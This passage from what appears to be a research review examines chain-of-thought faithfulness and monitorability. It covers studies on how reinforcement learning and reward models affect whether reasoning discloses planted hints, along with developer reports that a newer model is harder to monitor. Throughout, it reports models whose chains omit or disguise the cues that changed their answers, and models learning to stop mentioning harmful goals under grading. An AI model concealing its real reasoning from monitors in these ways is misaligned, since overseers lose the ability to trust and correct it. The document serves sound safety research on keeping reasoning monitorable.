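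The equivalent control for chains would use two copies of a model. A researcher could train one copy to follow professors and ignore answer keys, and the other to do the opposite. Both would then learn disclosure from the same examples, while a constraint like the one Guo and colleagues used kept their answers steady. If both copies named the professor as the influence equally often, they would have learned a general lesson about cues. If each named only the cue it followed, and did so on the questions where that cue changed its answer, its chains would reflect its own behaviour. The researcher would also have to delete the admissions and ask for the answers again, to find out whether the admissions report the influence or help produce it.

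Disclosure training has so far used answers that fall into a few categories. The refusal experiment comes closest to open-ended writing, because the model wrote free responses and a judge sorted them into refusals and compliance. It also gave the weakest of the three results. A similar method could work for fiction if the judge recorded one property of each story. For example, if the user mentions disliking sad endings, the simulator could read the plan and predict how often stories written without that remark would end happily. Training would reward plans that made the prediction accurate, though each prompt would need many stories.

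## What ordinary training does to faithfulness

In most of the training that shapes a chain of thought, developers reward correct answers where a program can check them, and responses that people like where it can't. Both kinds of reward can make chains more or less faithful, although neither is designed to.

### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems seems to improve disclosure for a while. Two studies cited in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) measured monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from the chain what influenced the answer. It often rose early in training, then levelled off or fell. One study is by Chen, Benton and colleagues, who also ran the cue tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and the other is *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan, Wang and colleagues.

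To find out when this happens, Xiong and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, on several kinds of problem. They rewarded only correct answers and the right format. During training, they planted hints in test questions and had another language model read each chain of thought and judge whether the hint had changed the answer.

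Their score is the square of the G-mean that Hase and Potts used, so a monitor that detects 70% of influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.63. The table averages the two models' results on questions about science, code, medicine and general knowledge.

| Training problems | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change over the next 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
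| All four kinds mixed | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Training on mathematics alone also raised the score on the other subjects, and the scores on science, code and general questions tended to rise and fall together. However, all these tests used a checkable answer and a planted hint. The team also tested the models on Scruples, a collection of everyday moral anecdotes, but its main analysis doesn't discuss those results separately.

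The early gains are somewhat inflated because they compare the best score in the first 300 steps with the starting score, so random variation alone would produce some apparent improvement. Training Qwen3-4B only on science lowered its score slightly on science questions and substantially on code.

Training on instruction-following problems, in which the response has to meet stated constraints, improved faithfulness most consistently. Adding 600 steps on these problems after other training raised Qwen3-4B's best score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the distilled model's from 0.42 to 0.57. The longer total training may explain some of the increase, though extra steps on other problems had achieved little.

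Xiong and colleagues then examined the models' attention for the source of the gains. Monitorability rose as the chain and the answer attended more to the prompt, but tended to fall as the answer attended more to the chain. A model that has learned to attend more to the prompt may simply be more likely to mention a hint in it. Xiong and colleagues warn that such a model could score well even if its answer doesn't depend on its reasoning.

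They tested that possibility by changing the conclusion at the end of a chain and checking whether the answer followed. In Qwen3-4B, versions with better disclosure also followed the changed conclusion more often on most tasks. In the distilled model, the relationship was less consistent on general questions. This test is better evidence than attention, which is only an indirect sign of reliance. It suggests that disclosure and reliance on the chain improved together in Qwen3-4B, but not reliably in the distilled model.

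The distilled model also averaged higher across subjects after training on easy mathematics problems (0.39) than after training on hard ones (0.21). Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved too few of the hard problems to learn consistent ways of reasoning. Both models scored lower when the test questions were harder. Ablation tests had shown models relying more on their chains as questions got harder, so difficulty may both increase reliance and reduce disclosure. A model that can't work out an answer has more use for a hint, and it may not disclose that it used one.

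### Rewards for responses that people like

Chat models also learn from reward models, which are language models that score responses in place of human judges. A reward model receives the prompt and the response but has no access to the process that produced the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) argue in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that this encourages chains of thought that look acceptable but leave out what the chat model did.

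They tested this with two tasks in which the prompt contained a useful cue and an instruction not to use it. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B solved algebra problems with a prompt that included a "math book" containing the solution. In the second, it chose "his" or "her" to fill a gap in sentences such as "The client called the toolmaker after hearing a good review of ___ service and products", with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

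For the algebra problems, the reward model gave correct answers high scores if their chains didn't mention the solution, and lower scores if their chains admitted using it. The researchers then sampled 16 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The baseline in the table had no cue in the prompt.

| | One response (%) | Best of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra: correct answers | 75.2 | 93.6 |
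| Algebra: chains that admit using the solution | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Algebra: lead over the baseline (points) | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers | 56.7 | 72.4 |
| Pronouns: chains that acknowledge the profession | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| Pronouns: lead over the baseline (points) | 7.6 | 20.9 |

The pronoun results support the argument better than the algebra results. Selecting for reward nearly tripled the profession's influence, while acknowledgement rose by only seven points. In algebra, accuracy rose a lot but the lead over the baseline shrank, so most of the rise probably came from picking better solutions rather than more copying.

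Ferreira and colleagues also used the reward model's rankings to train the model with DPO. In seven of eight comparisons, the cue's influence grew, while the model's acknowledgement of the cue grew more slowly or fell.

The same pressure is likely to be stronger where no program can check the answer. A program can mark an algebra problem without reading the chain, so the chain's wording need not affect the reward. A person or a reward model has to judge the quality of a condolence message or a short story, and if the judge sees the reasoning, good-looking reasoning can earn a better score. In the dinner-party example, a chain about the babysitter's emergency sounds thoughtful, while "I will agree because the user wants me to" sounds bad, even if it is accurate. But both of Ferreira's tasks had a fixed set of answers, so this extension to open-ended writing is untested.

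The effect of training also depends on whether the chain of thought is part of the response. When a user asks an ordinary chat model to think aloud, the chain appears in the text that people and reward models judge. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), training pushes these chains to look helpful, just as it does any other output. Reasoning models write their chain separately from the final answer, which lets developers hide it from the people and reward models that score the answer.

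### What developers report about current models

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple check developed at Google DeepMind. A language model rates each chain for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and for coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Chains from several frontier models scored highly on difficult benchmarks.

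Coverage resembles Jia and colleagues' sufficiency condition, so a chain can score well on coverage and still omit a hint. Emmons and colleagues recommend using their check to track how design decisions affect chains, alongside tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

OpenAI's assessment of its own models became less favourable during 2026. In a post on whether models can control their chains of thought, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to interpret and monitor. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

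OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most chain lengths. OpenAI used evaluations designed by Guan and colleagues, which each test how well a monitor can determine whether a planted influence changed the answer, which steps the model took, or whether the output has a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task.

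Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some almost empty, that left out information the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of the same length. It remained in health questions that test the influence of a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chains gave reasons that looked independent of it.

On those health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did, so a patient reading Astra's answer might learn something that a monitor reading only the chain of thought would miss. Young found the opposite pattern in open-weight models, which often named a cue in their reasoning but left it out of the answer.

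OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggesting that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This fits earlier evidence that models rely less on their chains when they can do without them. If that explains the shorter chains, a model could become harder to monitor simply by becoming more capable.

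Astra also became better at controlling the content and style of its chain during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the chain caused this, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't either. It is still looking for the cause. These are one company's measurements of two models, and OpenAI attributes some of the smaller differences between the models to monitor errors. OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

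### Whether to reward the text of the chain

To preserve monitorability, OpenAI's training guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, recommend withholding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The fear is that a model would otherwise learn to write whatever reasoning earns a high reward. Xiong and colleagues cite several studies which indicate that optimising a chain against a monitor can make the chain less informative.

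Developers sometimes fail to follow this practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents at Anthropic. In one, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains to the reward function during training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI found that it had also accidentally graded the chain of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and concluded that the effect was probably small. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined that conclusion in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The graders had given nearly the same scores when they could see the chain, and the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant. The reviewer considered this moderately strong evidence for OpenAI's conclusion,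 enough to remove about 80% of the extra concern.

A narrow effect is still possible. Suppose a model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected training attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so the penalty would apply to about 15 attempts in a million. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without any visible change in the average scores.

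Hiding the chain of thought from graders may not be enough to keep it faithful. Redwood Research notes that rewards on a model's outputs can also change its chains, a process called spillover. A model that learns to sound agreeable in its answers may start to reason in an agreeable tone too, even if no grader reads the reasoning. This would matter particularly in dialogue and creative writing, where rewards depend on how the output reads.

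This practice conflicts with disclosure training, which deliberately shapes the text that OpenAI wants to leave alone. Hase and Potts reward a model for what its chain contains, and Turpin and colleagues fine-tune on chains that another model has edited. A developer who follows the guideline literally could not use Hase and Potts's method, because their simulator is an automated grader that reads the chain.

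A reward for how the chain looks differs from a reward for whether it matches the model's behaviour. A grader that judges only the text may prefer the chain about the babysitter to one that admits deferring to the user. The babysitter chain would fail with the simulator, because it wrongly suggests that the answer would be the same without the user's remark. A chain that falsely admitted deferring would also fail.

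Ferreira and colleagues applied the same principle to reward models. They removed the forbidden cue, asked the question again and included in the reward model's input whether the answer had changed. This made misleading explanations less common in their two tasks. But the reward model may still give a lower score to an explanation that admits using the cue, because the instructions forbid it. The safest way for the answering model to score well is to stop using the cue, so this method may do more to remove the cue's influence than to make explanations disclose it.

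The reply is sound, but it covers only the influences that developers think to vary. The models that Hase and Potts trained to disclose cues were no better at explaining their answers to related questions, so a model could learn to mention professors and answer keys but no other influences. A model might also learn to satisfy the simulator with a stock phrase. Developers could reduce both risks by leaving some kinds of cue out of training and testing on them later, and by checking that people who read the chains make the same predictions as the simulator.

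They would also need to hide the chain from every other grader. If one grader rewards the model for admitting deference and another penalises the admission for sounding servile, the model may learn to disclose only the influences that sound respectable. OpenAI is looking for training that encourages monitorability without giving models a reason to conceal their reasoning. The changes to reinforcement learning that Jia and colleagues tested are one candidate, because they alter how the model learns from its reward without scoring the chain's text.
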